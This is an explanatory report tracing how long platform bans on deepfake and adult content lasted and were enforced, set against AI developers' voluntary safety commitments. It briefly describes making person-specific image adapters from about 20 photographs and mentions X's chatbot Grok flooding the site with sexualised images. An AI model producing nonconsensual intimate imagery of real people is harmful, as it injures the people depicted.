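# How Long Voluntary Platform Content Bans Have Lasted, and What That Suggests About AI Developers' Safety Commitments

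## What is a voluntary ban, and what does it mean for one to last?

Since 2018, social networks, pornography sites and sites that distribute AI models have banned various kinds of synthetic sexual content, often before any law required it. Each company promises not to host something that draws visitors and money, while users who want the material can go to a rival that has made no such promise. How long these promises last now interests people with no particular concern with pornography, because the companies that build the most capable AI models have also made costly promises that competitors may not match, such as testing a model before release or withholding it if it proves too dangerous. Most of those promises date from 2023 or later, whereas some of the content bans are old enough to have already ended.

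A voluntary ban is a company's rule against a kind of content, adopted when no law at the time requires it. A single removal does not count because it is not a rule. A ban remains voluntary in origin even if a legislature later requires it.

### Deepfakes, adapters and model-hosting sites

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, trace sexual deepfakes to a Reddit forum that journalists discovered in 2017. The forum had more than 90,000 subscribers and specialised in putting celebrities' faces on pornographic performers. Reddit banned it in February 2018. The early software required technical skill and gave uneven results, but now anyone without such skill can upload a yearbook photograph to an app and get an "undressed"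 version within minutes. Sexual deepfakes are a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means nude or sexual images of a real person, genuine or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Ding and colleagues note that activists prefer such terms to "deepfake pornography" because the word "pornography" falsely implies that the subject agreed.

An adapter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small add-on file that teaches an image model a particular person, style or act. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for language models. An AI model consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers, and the ordinary way to teach it something new is to adjust all of them. Hu and colleagues froze the original matrix W₀ and trained only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that an input x yields W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x.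 A 12,288-by-12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers, but if B has four columns and A has four rows, the two together hold only about 98,000. For OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the method cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Hobbyists then took up the method for images. According to tutorials and model descriptions collected in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), making an adapter for a particular person can take as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer. The finished file does nothing until a user loads it alongside the base model, and it contains no images for a moderator to review.

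A model-hosting site is a site where users upload and download AI models, rather than the images those models make. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) treats uploading by outsiders as the defining feature, and so excludes services such as Midjourney, an image generator that customers can query but not easily modify and re-upload. Hugging Face hosts models of all kinds and had more than 300,000 model repositories by August 2023; Civitai specialises in image models. These sites were slow to adopt rules. In the summer of 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded to Hugging Face a language model that he had trained on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case. Its chief executive first said that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and made it harder to run. The staff then blocked access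 completely, although one user objected that "a model is a tool". Hugging Face removed the model without making a rule, so there was no ban whose duration could be measured.

### Three kinds of ban

A ban on nonconsensual synthetic imagery is the narrowest. A site that allows pornography can adopt one and keep most of its traffic, but its moderators must then decide whether the person in an image is real and whether she consented, which they can seldom tell from the image alone. A ban on all adult content avoids those decisions, but it also removes lawful material that many users came for, so the site loses more traffic and rivals stand to gain the most.

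A ban on tools covers the models, adapters and apps that make the imagery. Gorwa and Veale explain its appeal by noting that a single image may distress the people who see it, while someone can plug a model into an automated system that spreads its output across the internet. Such a ban is hard to apply because the same model may also have harmless uses, and the site's staff have to guess what strangers will do with it after downloading it.

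A company can keep to a ban on certain images while hosting the tools for making them. When Hawkins and colleagues examined Civitai, its policy prohibited portraying real people in "any mature or suggestive context" but did not expressly prohibit models of real people. An uploader who advertised an adapter for depicting a real person with inoffensive sample pictures therefore complied with the policy's wording but went against its intent. By December 2024 the site carried 34,439 models under the tag "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Counting the prohibited images on Civitai's pages and counting the models that could make them could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the ban was holding.

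### How a ban ends

There are five ways for a ban to end. The examples are invented.

- Repeal: the company deletes the rule or announces that it no longer applies. A video site that banned all nudity in 2019 tells its users in 2022 that they may post it again.
- Narrowing: the rule stays but covers less, or gains exceptions or conditions. A forum that barred every face-swapped nude amends the rule to permit those with a "satire" label.
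- Lapse: the rule stays as written but the company does not enforce it. A social network dismisses the moderators who handled reports of deepfakes and leaves the ban in its terms of service.
- Closure: the site shuts and the rule goes with it. A small adapter library bans models of real people and runs out of money eleven months later.
- Replacement by law: a legislature requires what the company had promised. A photo site undertakes to remove nonconsensual nudes within three days, and a new statute gives it two.

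A company chooses to repeal or narrow a ban, and the change usually leaves a dated text. When a site closes or a statute replaces the ban, the company has not gone back on its promise, and an observer can conclude only that the promise stood on paper for at least that long. A lapse leaves no text, so somebody has to look for it. Displacement, the movement of banned content or tools to another site, differs from these endings because it is an effect that a ban may have while still in force.

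### Written duration and enforced duration

A ban's written duration is the time from its adoption to its repeal or narrowing. Its enforced duration is the time from adoption to the first well-documented lapse.

Suppose that an image site called Larkspur bans sexual deepfakes on 1 March 2018. On 10 May a reporter writes that she flagged forty such images in early April and all of them are still up. Larkspur does not reply. It keeps the rule unchanged in its terms until 1 March 2026, when it adds an exception for public figures. The ban's written duration is eight years and its enforced duration is ten weeks. Both figures are correct, but giving only one as "how long the ban lasted" would mislead readers who had the other in mind.

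Larkspur is a plausible case. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated 50 nude images of people who do not exist, posted them on X (formerly Twitter) and reported them. They reported 25 under X's own rule against nonconsensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringements, which US law obliges a platform to act on promptly. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 reported under its own rule in three weeks, and imposed no penalty on those accounts. The sample is small, the images showed no real victim, and a copyright complaint comes with a name, an address and a legal claim, so staff can act on it without having to judge consent, but these differences don't easily explain why X removed none of the second group. X could evidently take an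 image down in about a day, and did so when a statute backed the request.

Both measures tend to overstate how long a company kept its ban. Enforced duration runs until somebody documents a failure, so a site that no researcher or reporter ever tests will appear to have enforced its rule throughout. It also ends at the first lapse, though enforcement may recover later. A lapse requires evidence that the company was not applying the rule; one overlooked image is not enough, since every large site misses some. Written duration depends on someone having kept the old text. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) assembled every retrievable public version of the safety documents of twelve AI developers and found nine files that a developer had replaced with reworded ones at the same web address or under the same version label. Zhu also needed a separate category for promises that no longer appeared in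 the main document and remained only in a companion paper or among non-binding recommendations. Whether such a move counts as narrowing is a matter of judgement.

Sociologists have studied the gap between the two measures. Zhu cites Meyer and Rowan, and Brunsson, on organisations that "decouple" the formal structure they display from what they do. On this account, a rule can last a long time on paper because it no longer constrains anyone.

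### What AI developers promise, and to whom

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure, release or hold back its models. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight such commitments to the White House, ranging from testing models for biological and cyber dangers to protecting them against theft. Nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that no one created a mechanism to monitor the commitments. The signatories expected law to replace the commitments, which they said they intended to follow until regulations on the same issues came into force.

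Other commitments are made to the public. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Zhu, each framework sets thresholds of dangerous capability, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what happens if it has. The most demanding consequence is a pause clause, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic has since removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

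On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The companies also agreed to keep their systems from hacking into others "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

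There are theoretical reasons to doubt that such promises survive competition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow, because rivals that spend less on safety can undercut them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between laboratories and concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. The September accord contains no pledge about speed, and the model's conclusion is a prediction that can be tested only by how laboratories behave over some years.

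Few AI commitments are that old, so people who want to forecast how they will fare turn to older industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) looks to medicines and aircraft. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937. In aviation, industry leaders themselves championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards, although the standards became strict only after later crashes. Both histories show how safety laws came about. They are less useful for judging how long a company keeps a costly promise when no law requires it and a competitor takes the business. The content bans are closer to that situation, and they involve software, fast-changing technology and, in a few cases, the same companies.

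### Degrees of voluntariness

Voluntary rules vary in how tightly they bind. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes AI industry self-regulation as relying on reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure instead of government action. Contracts can bind tightly, since a supplier is free to refuse a customer's terms but loses the customer if it does. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) gives the example of Nike, Apple and Walmart, which write workplace safety and child labour standards into their contracts with suppliers in countries where regulation is weak.

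Websites depend on other firms in a similar way. A payment processor can stop handling a site's card payments, and an app store can remove its app. Ding and colleagues include both services in their map of the technologies that sustain AI-made intimate imagery. The National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of the US states, has written to payment processors and search engines about such imagery. If a site bans deepfakes a week after its card processor complains, no law forced it to, but its choice was hardly free. Such a ban may last only as long as the processor keeps up the pressure.

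The prospect of a law can have the same effect. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* observes that industries often regulate themselves to shape public rules they regard as inevitable. A company with that motive has less reason to keep its rule once regulation looks less likely. The September accord maintains a faint threat of regulation by referring to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the document "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks, in Basu's account, treated it as if the work were finished.

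Sometimes the law requires only part of what a voluntary ban covers. When Qiwei and colleagues ran their test, no US law required platforms to remove intimate images because they were nonconsensual. Federal law now requires platforms to take down such images when people report them. A site's older ban may go further, for instance by covering adapters, and only that extra part is still voluntary. Safety frameworks are in a similar position. California requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain one. A developer can still change its framework to promise less, but California's statute requires it to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days.

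## What happened to the 2018 bans on deepfake pornography?

In early 2018, five companies banned deepfake pornography within a span of less than two weeks. Four of those bans are still written policy, and the fifth ended only when its site closed. Enforcement failed much sooner, in one case within about ten weeks.

### From Discord to Reddit in twelve days

The bans followed press coverage closely. Vice's reporters came across the first videos in December 2017, made by a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes", according to *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). Other people soon made their own with a program named FakeApp, and traded videos and advice on Reddit and on Discord, a chat service made up of user-run servers. Discord closed one such server, with about 150 people logged in, shortly after a reporter asked about it, according to Business Insider's *Discord just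 shut down a chat group dedicated to sharing porn videos*. Sophos News (2018) places the closure on a Friday, which was 26 January. Discord's representative said that nonconsensual pornography "warrants an instant shut down on the servers whenever we identify it".

By the end of the month, deepfakes were disappearing from Gfycat, a host for short looping videos where many Reddit users stored their work. Some uploaders did not know why, and one guessed that it "could be a copyright issue", as Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun* reported. On 6 February, Pornhub said that it did "not tolerate any nonconsensual content on the site", including deepfakes. Twitter announced its position at almost the same time. Vice had asked Twitter about an account called @mydeepfakes, and the company suspended it within hours.

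Reddit, where the largest community had formed, held out longest and did not answer Vice's requests for comment for 12 days. The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) still listed it among the holdouts on the morning of 7 February. Reddit closed the deepfakes forum at about 1 p.m. Eastern time that day. The BBC, as quoted in The Week's *Deepfakes*, described Reddit as under growing pressure because the other sites had already acted. In this fortnight, competitors' choices pushed a reluctant company towards a ban. The rule was also fairly easy to adopt, since Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub could all keep hosting pornography made with consent, and did.

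Only Reddit added new text to its rules. Twitter pointed to its existing policy against intimate images "produced or distributed without their consent", and Discord to its existing rules on revenge pornography. Pornhub said that deepfakes already violated its terms of service. Gfycat had the weakest basis, a clause that let it remove whatever it found "objectionable". According to Digital Trends, Reddit had prohibited nude images posted without the subject's permission since 2015, and had later combined that rule with its rule on the sexualisation of minors. On 7 February it separated the two and extended the rule on nude images to "depictions that have been faked". Naked Security's *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub* prints the new wording in full. The change immediately led Reddit to also close r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes, two forums whose members had for years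 used ordinary photo-editing software to paste famous faces onto pornographic performers. Evidently Reddit had not been treating the old rule as a ban on fakes.

This difference affects how to date the bans. Twitter's rule was older than deepfakes, but nobody outside the company could have known that it covered them until Twitter announced it in 2018, so that announcement is the sensible starting point. A ban of this kind could also end without any dated record, because a company can stop interpreting a general rule as covering deepfakes without changing the rule's text.

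Members of the Reddit forum had been looking for other places to gather before it closed, and Vice found them on new Discord channels and their own websites. Some discussed building a distributed platform that no company could shut down. Reddit left up r/FakeApp and other forums that carried no pornography, so users could still get advice there on the software, even though Reddit had just banned the pornography it was best known for producing.

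### The text of the rules since 2018

None of the five companies has repealed its ban. The clearest evidence comes from X (Twitter until 2023), because two dated versions of its policy survive.

X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021), dated December, prohibited images that "superimpose or otherwise digitally manipulate an individual's face onto another person's nude body". X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026), dated August, names AI and deepfakes, extends the ban to merely suggestive material, and forbids users from prompting an AI tool for such images of a real person, whether or not the tool complies. The ban on prompting came after X's own chatbot, Grok, had flooded the site with sexualised images. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) cites a January 2026 report on that episode. The newer policy also lets anyone report a violation, whereas under the older one X might need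 to hear from the person depicted before it acted on a face-swap.

The penalty has weakened, however. In 2018 Twitter said it would suspend anyone it identified as the original poster of such material, and by 2021 it promised to "immediately and permanently suspend" them. Under the 2026 text, X only "may suspend" them. X has also added exceptions. It now accepts an approving reply from the person depicted as a sign of explicit consent, and it permits "political satire, memes, humor or non-sexual edits critical of public figures". Because "non-sexual" seems to modify only "edits", a user could argue that a sexual deepfake of a politician is satire. If X accepted that argument, the ban would be narrower than before. If the exception covers only jokes that the old rule never prohibited, the ban is wider than before, but the penalty is weaker. X's short list of rules still includes the sentence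 that Twitter quoted to reporters in 2018.

Reddit amended its rule in July 2023 to say that the rule does not apply to AI-generated sexual media showing fictional people. htxt quotes Reddit's explanation that AI-generated sexual media still violates the rule "if it depicts a real, identifiable person". The amendment clarified the 2018 ban more than it narrowed it, since the ban concerned images of real people who had not given permission. A later copy of Reddit's sitewide rules, on the US Supreme Court's website, also forbids posting "intimate or sexually-explicit media of someone without their consent".

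Discord first acted against deepfakes under its general rule against nonconsensual pornography, and later named them in its written policy. By October 2023, its *Non-Consensual Adult Intimate Media Policy Explainer Page* (2023) listed deepfakes as an example of prohibited material, and the current version, *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, still does. Discord had already extended the general rule to a tool in 2019, when it closed a server selling DeepNude, an app that "undressed" women in photographs. Vice's *Discord Banned a Server Selling DeepNude* reports that the company gave the same reason as for the deepfakes server, that nonconsensual pornography was against its rules.

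The evidence for Pornhub is a spokesperson's statement, made some years after the ban, that deepfakes are not allowed there or on the other sites of its parent company, Aylo. 404 Media published the statement after a reporter asked about a particular video, which Pornhub then disabled pending review.

Gfycat's ban lasted about five years and seven months, until Gfycat's owner, the social media company Snap, shut the site on 1 September 2023. Engadget's *Gfycat is shutting down on September 1st* (2023) reported the closure and Snap's statement that it would delete everything on the site. Nothing in the announcement connected the closure with deepfakes.

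### Early failures at Pornhub and Gfycat

The first well-documented lapse came in April 2018, when Charlie Warzel of BuzzFeed typed "deepfake" into the search box on Pornhub's home page and found more than 70 deepfake videos. He acknowledged that banned material often slips through on large sites but called these violations "especially flagrant". The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018), published on 19 April, reported that Pornhub had blocked the search term "deepfakes" but not "deepfake" or "deep fakes", so the company had made some effort to enforce the ban. The videos were a tiny share of a collection that grew by millions a year, but the uploaders had labelled them as deepfakes, so Pornhub could have found them without judging whether a face was real or a performer had consented. On this evidence, Pornhub enforced the ban for a little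 over ten weeks.

Pornhub had said that it would remove deepfakes as soon as it became aware of them, which in practice meant waiting for users to flag them. Gfycat went further, announcing in February 2018 that software would catch deepfakes as users uploaded them. Hathaway's *Websites are using software to detect fake celebrity porn* described the site as leading the way. The approach combined two existing programs. Project Maru recognised the faces of well-known people in a clip and tagged them, and Project Angora searched the web for a higher-resolution version of the same clip. If Maru recognised an actress in a video that Angora traced to footage of somebody else, the face was probably a fake. Even in principle, the approach had a gap, because it needed plenty of reference pictures, which exist for film stars but not for a former girlfriend or a classmate.

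About half a year after the ban, Vice's *Gfycat’s AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn’t Working* reported that the software had failed with film stars too. Several of the most popular celebrity deepfakes were still at their original addresses. Gfycat explained that the software checked only new uploads, and that running it over the more than 40 million older items would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. "We're still a startup," a spokesperson wrote. The company removed the videos after the reporter sent it the links. She then uploaded one of them again as a new file, which the software was supposed to check, and it was still up several hours later. This was only one upload, and a moderator might have caught it the next day. The old videos are stronger evidence, because Gfycat knew about the backlog and had decided that clearing it was not worth the money.

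Vice's reporter also found deepfakes "easily accessible" on Pornhub that summer. Two years later Sensity, a company that sells deepfake detection, counted up to 1,000 deepfake uploads a month to leading pornography sites, where the videos drew millions of views. Sensity's chief executive, Giorgio Patrini, said of the sites that "they don't really consider this a problem", according to InsideHook, which was relaying a report in WIRED. Sensity had a commercial interest in persuading them that it was. The figure also combines several sites and does not account for videos the sites later took down, so it does not measure Pornhub's enforcement. It does show that people were still uploading deepfakes to the largest pornography sites despite the 2018 bans.

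### Pornhub and the card companies

Pornhub's largest removal of videos came in December 2020, but deepfakes were not the reason. In a New York Times column, Nicholas Kristof had accused the site of showing videos of rape and of children. Visa and Mastercard opened investigations on Monday 7 December, and Pornhub barred uploads from unverified users the next day. On Thursday both card companies stopped handling payments on the site, as Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020) reported. On Sunday evening, 13 December, Pornhub began suspending all videos from unverified users. According to Vice's *Pornhub Just Purged All Unverified Content From the Platform*, the video count in the site's search bar fell from about 13.5 million to 4.7 million by Monday morning, though it briefly rose again to 7.2 million.

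Nobody knows how many of the missing videos were deepfakes. Many were pirated films, memes and jokes rather than pornography. The new rule made it harder to upload a deepfake anonymously, but at first it verified only the uploader, who had to send a photograph of himself holding a sign with his username. The photograph proved nothing about the woman whose face appeared in his video. On 23 January 2024, Pornhub began to require identity and consent documents for everyone shown in a video before it could go live, according to CTV News' *Pornhub owner touts new policies to prevent illegal videos on its site*. Moderators no longer have to spot deepfakes by eye, because an uploader who cannot produce the documents cannot publish the video.

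Pornhub presented the purge as leadership. It said that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had never verified all their uploaders, and that campaigners had singled it out because it was a pornography site. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later gave a different account of the company's motives. It and the state of Utah sued Aylo in September 2025. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that from 2018 onwards the company promised to review flagged videos quickly, then ignored hundreds of thousands of flags for years. When staff went through them in 2020 and 2021, they removed thousands of videos as nonconsensual or as showing children. The allegations concern nonconsensual material in general, not deepfakes specifically. But Pornhub had said it would enforce its deepfake ban through user flags,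 so if the FTC is right, the ban relied on a process that barely operated.

The complaint also suggests that competition discouraged enforcement. In February 2020, after the BBC had reported on videos with titles about sleeping and drunken teenagers, a senior employee declined to remove them, writing in an internal email that doing so "hurts us" when "our competitors allow it". The prospect of losing the card companies' business had more effect, but not for long. After Mastercard threatened a $400,000 fine over a single channel in June 2020, Pornhub's head of compliance ordered an audit, which identified 35 channels for removal. The company suspended them but, according to the FTC, restored about 30 over his objections once the danger of fines had passed. CADE's *FTC and Utah take action against Pornhub operators* reports that Aylo would pay $5 million and overhaul its safeguards under a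 proposed settlement, which would leave these claims untested at trial. If the claims are accurate, the company enforced its rules in bursts and relaxed enforcement when outside pressure eased.

### The audit of X

Reporters' searches show that banned material was present on a site, but not why it stayed there. An experiment that Qiwei and colleagues ran on X in 2024 gives better evidence of the reason, because the researchers varied almost nothing but the legal status of the complaint. X removed every image reported for copyright and none reported under its own rule.

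The researchers generated pictures of five fictional women, nude from the waist up, and checked with facial recognition software and reverse-image searches that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, using the same hashtags. The accounts followed similar neutral accounts, such as ones about cooking or pets, and posted nothing else. The researchers waited at least ten days to give X time to find the pictures on its own, and all 50 stayed up. Posing as the women shown, they then reported the posts of five accounts as nonconsensual nudity. About a week later, they reported the posts of the other five as copyright violations. They reported each post separately, and both types of report included the words "I do not consent to it being posted. Please remove this immediately."

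The copyright removals took about 20 hours on average. X did not reply to any of the nudity complaints. The 2021 policy, which promised immediate and permanent suspension, was in force at the time, but Qiwei and colleagues did not record even a notice to the five accounts concerned.

The sample of 50 is effectively smaller than it looks, but the split between the two kinds of report was so clean that chance is an unlikely explanation. X took down all the copies of a given woman's picture within minutes of each other, which suggests that a moderator or a program was handling the complaints in batches, so the 25 copyright removals may amount to only about five decisions. Even if we count only the ten accounts, and X had picked five of them to act against without regard to the kind of report, the chance of its picking exactly the five reported for copyright would be one in 252.

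The study's design supports legal liability as the explanation. The copyright reports invoked the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. No federal law yet covered the removal of intimate images, and another statute, known as Section 230, shielded platforms from liability for most of what their users posted. X could therefore lose money by ignoring a copyright complaint, but would break only its own rule by ignoring one about nudity.

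The two groups of reports also differed in other ways. X had rejected a short copyright notice in a trial run and asked for more detail, so the final copyright reports were longer and more formal. The nudity form asked for official identification, which could not be supplied for a fictional woman, and X may have set those reports aside for lack of proof. This explanation would be stronger if X had asked for the missing proof, as it had asked for more detail on the copyright notice. The experiment also cannot show whether X responded to the copyright reports because it feared a lawsuit or because it had staff and routines for handling legal complaints. X received more than 150,000 copyright notices in 2021 and presumably had a department for them. But a company sets up such a department because the law obliges it to respond, so the second explanation also depends on legal pressure.

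The results are harder to extend to other sites and other victims. The study covers one platform in one year, after Elon Musk bought it and shifted its priorities towards free speech. All five fictional women were white and looked to be in their twenties or thirties. The pictures averaged about eight views each, and a site that deals first with the most widely seen images might never reach them. A famous victim can get a different response. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X for days, and one post reportedly reached 45 million views before the company took it down. X then temporarily blocked all searches for her name, as Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X* reported. X took too long, but it could evidently act without a copyright complaint when a case drew enough attention.

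Qiwei Li, the audit's lead author, concludes in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." The audit supports this for ordinary complaints about little-known people. The Swift episode and the 2018 suspension of @mydeepfakes suggest that bad publicity also works, though few victims can generate it.

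Most victims of deepfakes cannot use the faster route, a copyright claim. Copyright in a photograph belongs to whoever took it. Charles Duan of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Vice in 2018 that the strongest claim to a face-swapped video belongs to the maker of the original pornography, not to the woman whose face was added. The fictional women in the audit could claim copyright only because the researchers had made the pictures. Even a successful claim may not remove every copy. When the researchers tested duplicates, X removed the one they had reported and left an identical one up.

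### Evidence on Discord and Reddit, and later checks

Researchers have not tested the other surviving bans as carefully. Discord's first serious lapse on record dates from July 2023, when the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) published a dossier on it. NCOSE (2023) reports that its researchers needed only a few clicks to find some of the servers trading in sexual deepfakes and other abusive material, and that they got in with an account registered to a minor. NCOSE campaigns against all pornography and was looking for the worst examples, so its dossier cannot show how common such servers were, but it does show that they were easy to find more than five years after Discord had promised an "instant shut down". It also describes Reddit as inundated with links to these servers. If so, Reddit was again serving as a directory for material stored elsewhere, much as it had in early 2018,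 when the forum's videos were mostly on Gfycat and similar hosts. NCOSE's description of Reddit is weaker evidence than a test of what Reddit does with a reported image.

The more recent checks have mostly examined procedures. In May 2026, when a federal law began requiring platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in eight days. Such a check can establish that victims have a way to report images, but not that platforms act on the reports. X, for example, had a working form for nonconsensual nudity throughout the 2024 audit.

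The audit predates both X's current policy and the removal law. According to X's page *US Take It Down Act*, users can open the menu on a post, choose "Private or Non-Consensual Content," and report the image under the federal statute, separately from a report under X's own policy. Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment with a cleaner comparison, because both kinds of report concern consent and only one is backed by law.

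## Which content bans were openly reversed, and why?

The companies that banned deepfakes in 2018 still have those bans in their written policies. Other platforms have openly reversed a ban, and the two clearest cases involve sexual content in general, most of it lawful. Tumblr, a blogging site, banned most nudity in 2018 and allowed much of it again in 2022. OnlyFans, where subscribers pay individual performers, announced a ban on explicit content in August 2021 and suspended the plan six days later.

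### Tumblr's ban and the partial return

Tumblr's app disappeared from Apple's App Store on 16 November 2018, according to Silicon Republic's *Tumblr removed from App Store because of child abuse material* (2018). Tumblr at first said only that it was working on an issue with the app. After the news site CNET reported the cause, the company confirmed that users had posted images of child sexual abuse, according to Meyer's *Apple Pulled the Tumblr App Without Explanation* (2018). Tumblr's filters, which relied on an industry database, had missed the images.

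Those images were illegal and already against Tumblr's rules. But on 3 December, Tumblr's chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, announced a much wider ban, to start on 17 December. *Tumblr to Ban 'Adult Content.' Some Users Aren't Happy* (Stampler, 2018) quotes the ban's text, which barred photographs and videos of real genitals or "female-presenting nipples", and any depiction of a sex act, including drawings. Written erotica, nude art, pictures of breastfeeding and nudity in political or newsworthy posts could stay.

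D'Onofrio presented the rule as a step towards "a better, more positive Tumblr" and asked users not to confuse it with the site's stance on child abuse images. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought it impossible to separate the ban from Apple's removal of the app, but said it did not know whether Apple was the only reason. Indonesia had blocked Tumblr over pornography that year, and Facebook and YouTube already had similar rules. The Conversation also points to FOSTA-SESTA, a US law of early 2018 that made website operators liable for sex trafficking or sex work on their platforms. Walfisz reports in *Tumblr is bringing back nudity, reversing the infamous 2018 porn ban* that Apple restored the app only after Tumblr introduced the ban. No law obliged Tumblr to remove lawful nudity, so the ban was voluntary, but the company adopted it while new iPhone users could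 not install its app.

Tumblr's software for finding banned pictures removed far too much. EFF's list of wrongly flagged posts includes Pomeranian puppies, raw chicken and fully clothed selfies. Cory Doctorow's *Porn on Tumblr is a complicated subject* (Pluralistic, 2022) adds that the software blocked Tumblr's own post showing examples of permitted images. Pornhub, by contrast, had left up videos that were labeled as deepfakes in their titles.

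In August 2019 Verizon sold Tumblr to Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. Many users hoped that Automattic would lift the ban, but it said it had no plans to. In September 2022 Tumblr made its first change, introducing "community labels" that let people mark posts as sexual, violent or about addiction and let readers hide them. On 1 November the company announced that it again welcomed "the naked human form". According to Vice's comparison of the guidelines, the old ones had covered even artificial pictures realistic enough to be mistaken for photographs of people. The new ones allowed nudity under a label but still excluded sex acts and "content with an overt focus on genitalia", except in historically significant art.

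The original ban lasted three years and ten and a half months. The platform then narrowed it but kept the rule against explicit sex.

### What the ban cost

Accounts of the episode usually say that Tumblr lost 30% of its traffic. The figure comes from the analytics firm SimilarWeb. PinkNews' *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019) gives the firm's estimates as 521 million monthly page views in December 2018, 437 million in January and 370 million in February, a fall of 29%.

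The ban cannot have caused all of the drop in traffic. Techweez (2019) gives a figure of 642 million for February 2018, so Tumblr was losing traffic well before the ban. February is also three days shorter than December. Daily page views fell from about 16.8 million in December 2018 to 13.2 million in February 2019, or 21%. Between February and December 2018, they had been falling by about 3% a month. At that rate Tumblr would have lost about 6% by February 2019 anyway, so the ban could have caused a loss of about 15% of December's traffic.

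This estimate is based on three monthly figures and could be too high or too low. The ban was in force for the second half of December, and users had been announcing their departure since the 3rd, so the December figure may already be too low to serve as a baseline. But the app's absence from the App Store had kept new iPhone users away, which may explain some of the later loss. A loss of roughly 15% is at least plausible, because 2016 research cited by Stampler found that about 22% of Tumblr's users viewed pornography there, and many of them presumably came for other things too.

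The sale price is a much poorer guide to the ban's effect. Yahoo paid $1.1 billion for Tumblr in 2013 and Automattic reportedly paid less than $3 million, but Tumblr was already declining before the ban. Yahoo had written off $712 million of the purchase by the end of 2016, and Barredo calculated before the ban that new posts had fallen from more than 106 million a day in early 2014 to about 35 million. Verizon also may not have sought the highest price when it sold Tumblr. Axios' *A look at Tumblr's fall as it changes hands once again* (2019) called the deal "a fire sale for tax purposes", while the technology blogger Gruber (2019) concluded that Verizon had been looking for the best home for Tumblr. The ban probably reduced the value of a failing business, but the sale price does not show by how much.

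### Why Tumblr stopped at nudity

When the labels appeared, many users thought pornography was coming back. Automattic's chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, replied in a post that it was not. He said he agreed in principle with Tumblr's old approach, which he summed up as "go nuts, show nuts", but that by 2022 no internet company could operate under the rules Tumblr had started with in 2007 (Griffin, 2022, *Tumblr boss says the internet has fundamentally changed its stance on pornography*).

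Mullenweg put the card companies first among the obstacles to allowing pornography on Tumblr. If they objected to it, they could stop processing payments for everything Automattic sold, including unrelated services such as WordPress hosting. He put the app stores second. Apps accounted for 40% of Tumblr's new sign-ups and 85% of its page views, and he thought a permanent ban by Apple would probably force the site to close. He also said Apple's interpretation of its rules could change with the employee reviewing an update, so Tumblr could never be sure it had complied.

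Automattic's decision is easy to understand from these figures. Keeping the ban meant doing without an audience that had supplied perhaps 15% of page views, but lifting it put at risk the 85% of page views that came through apps, as well as the parent company's income.

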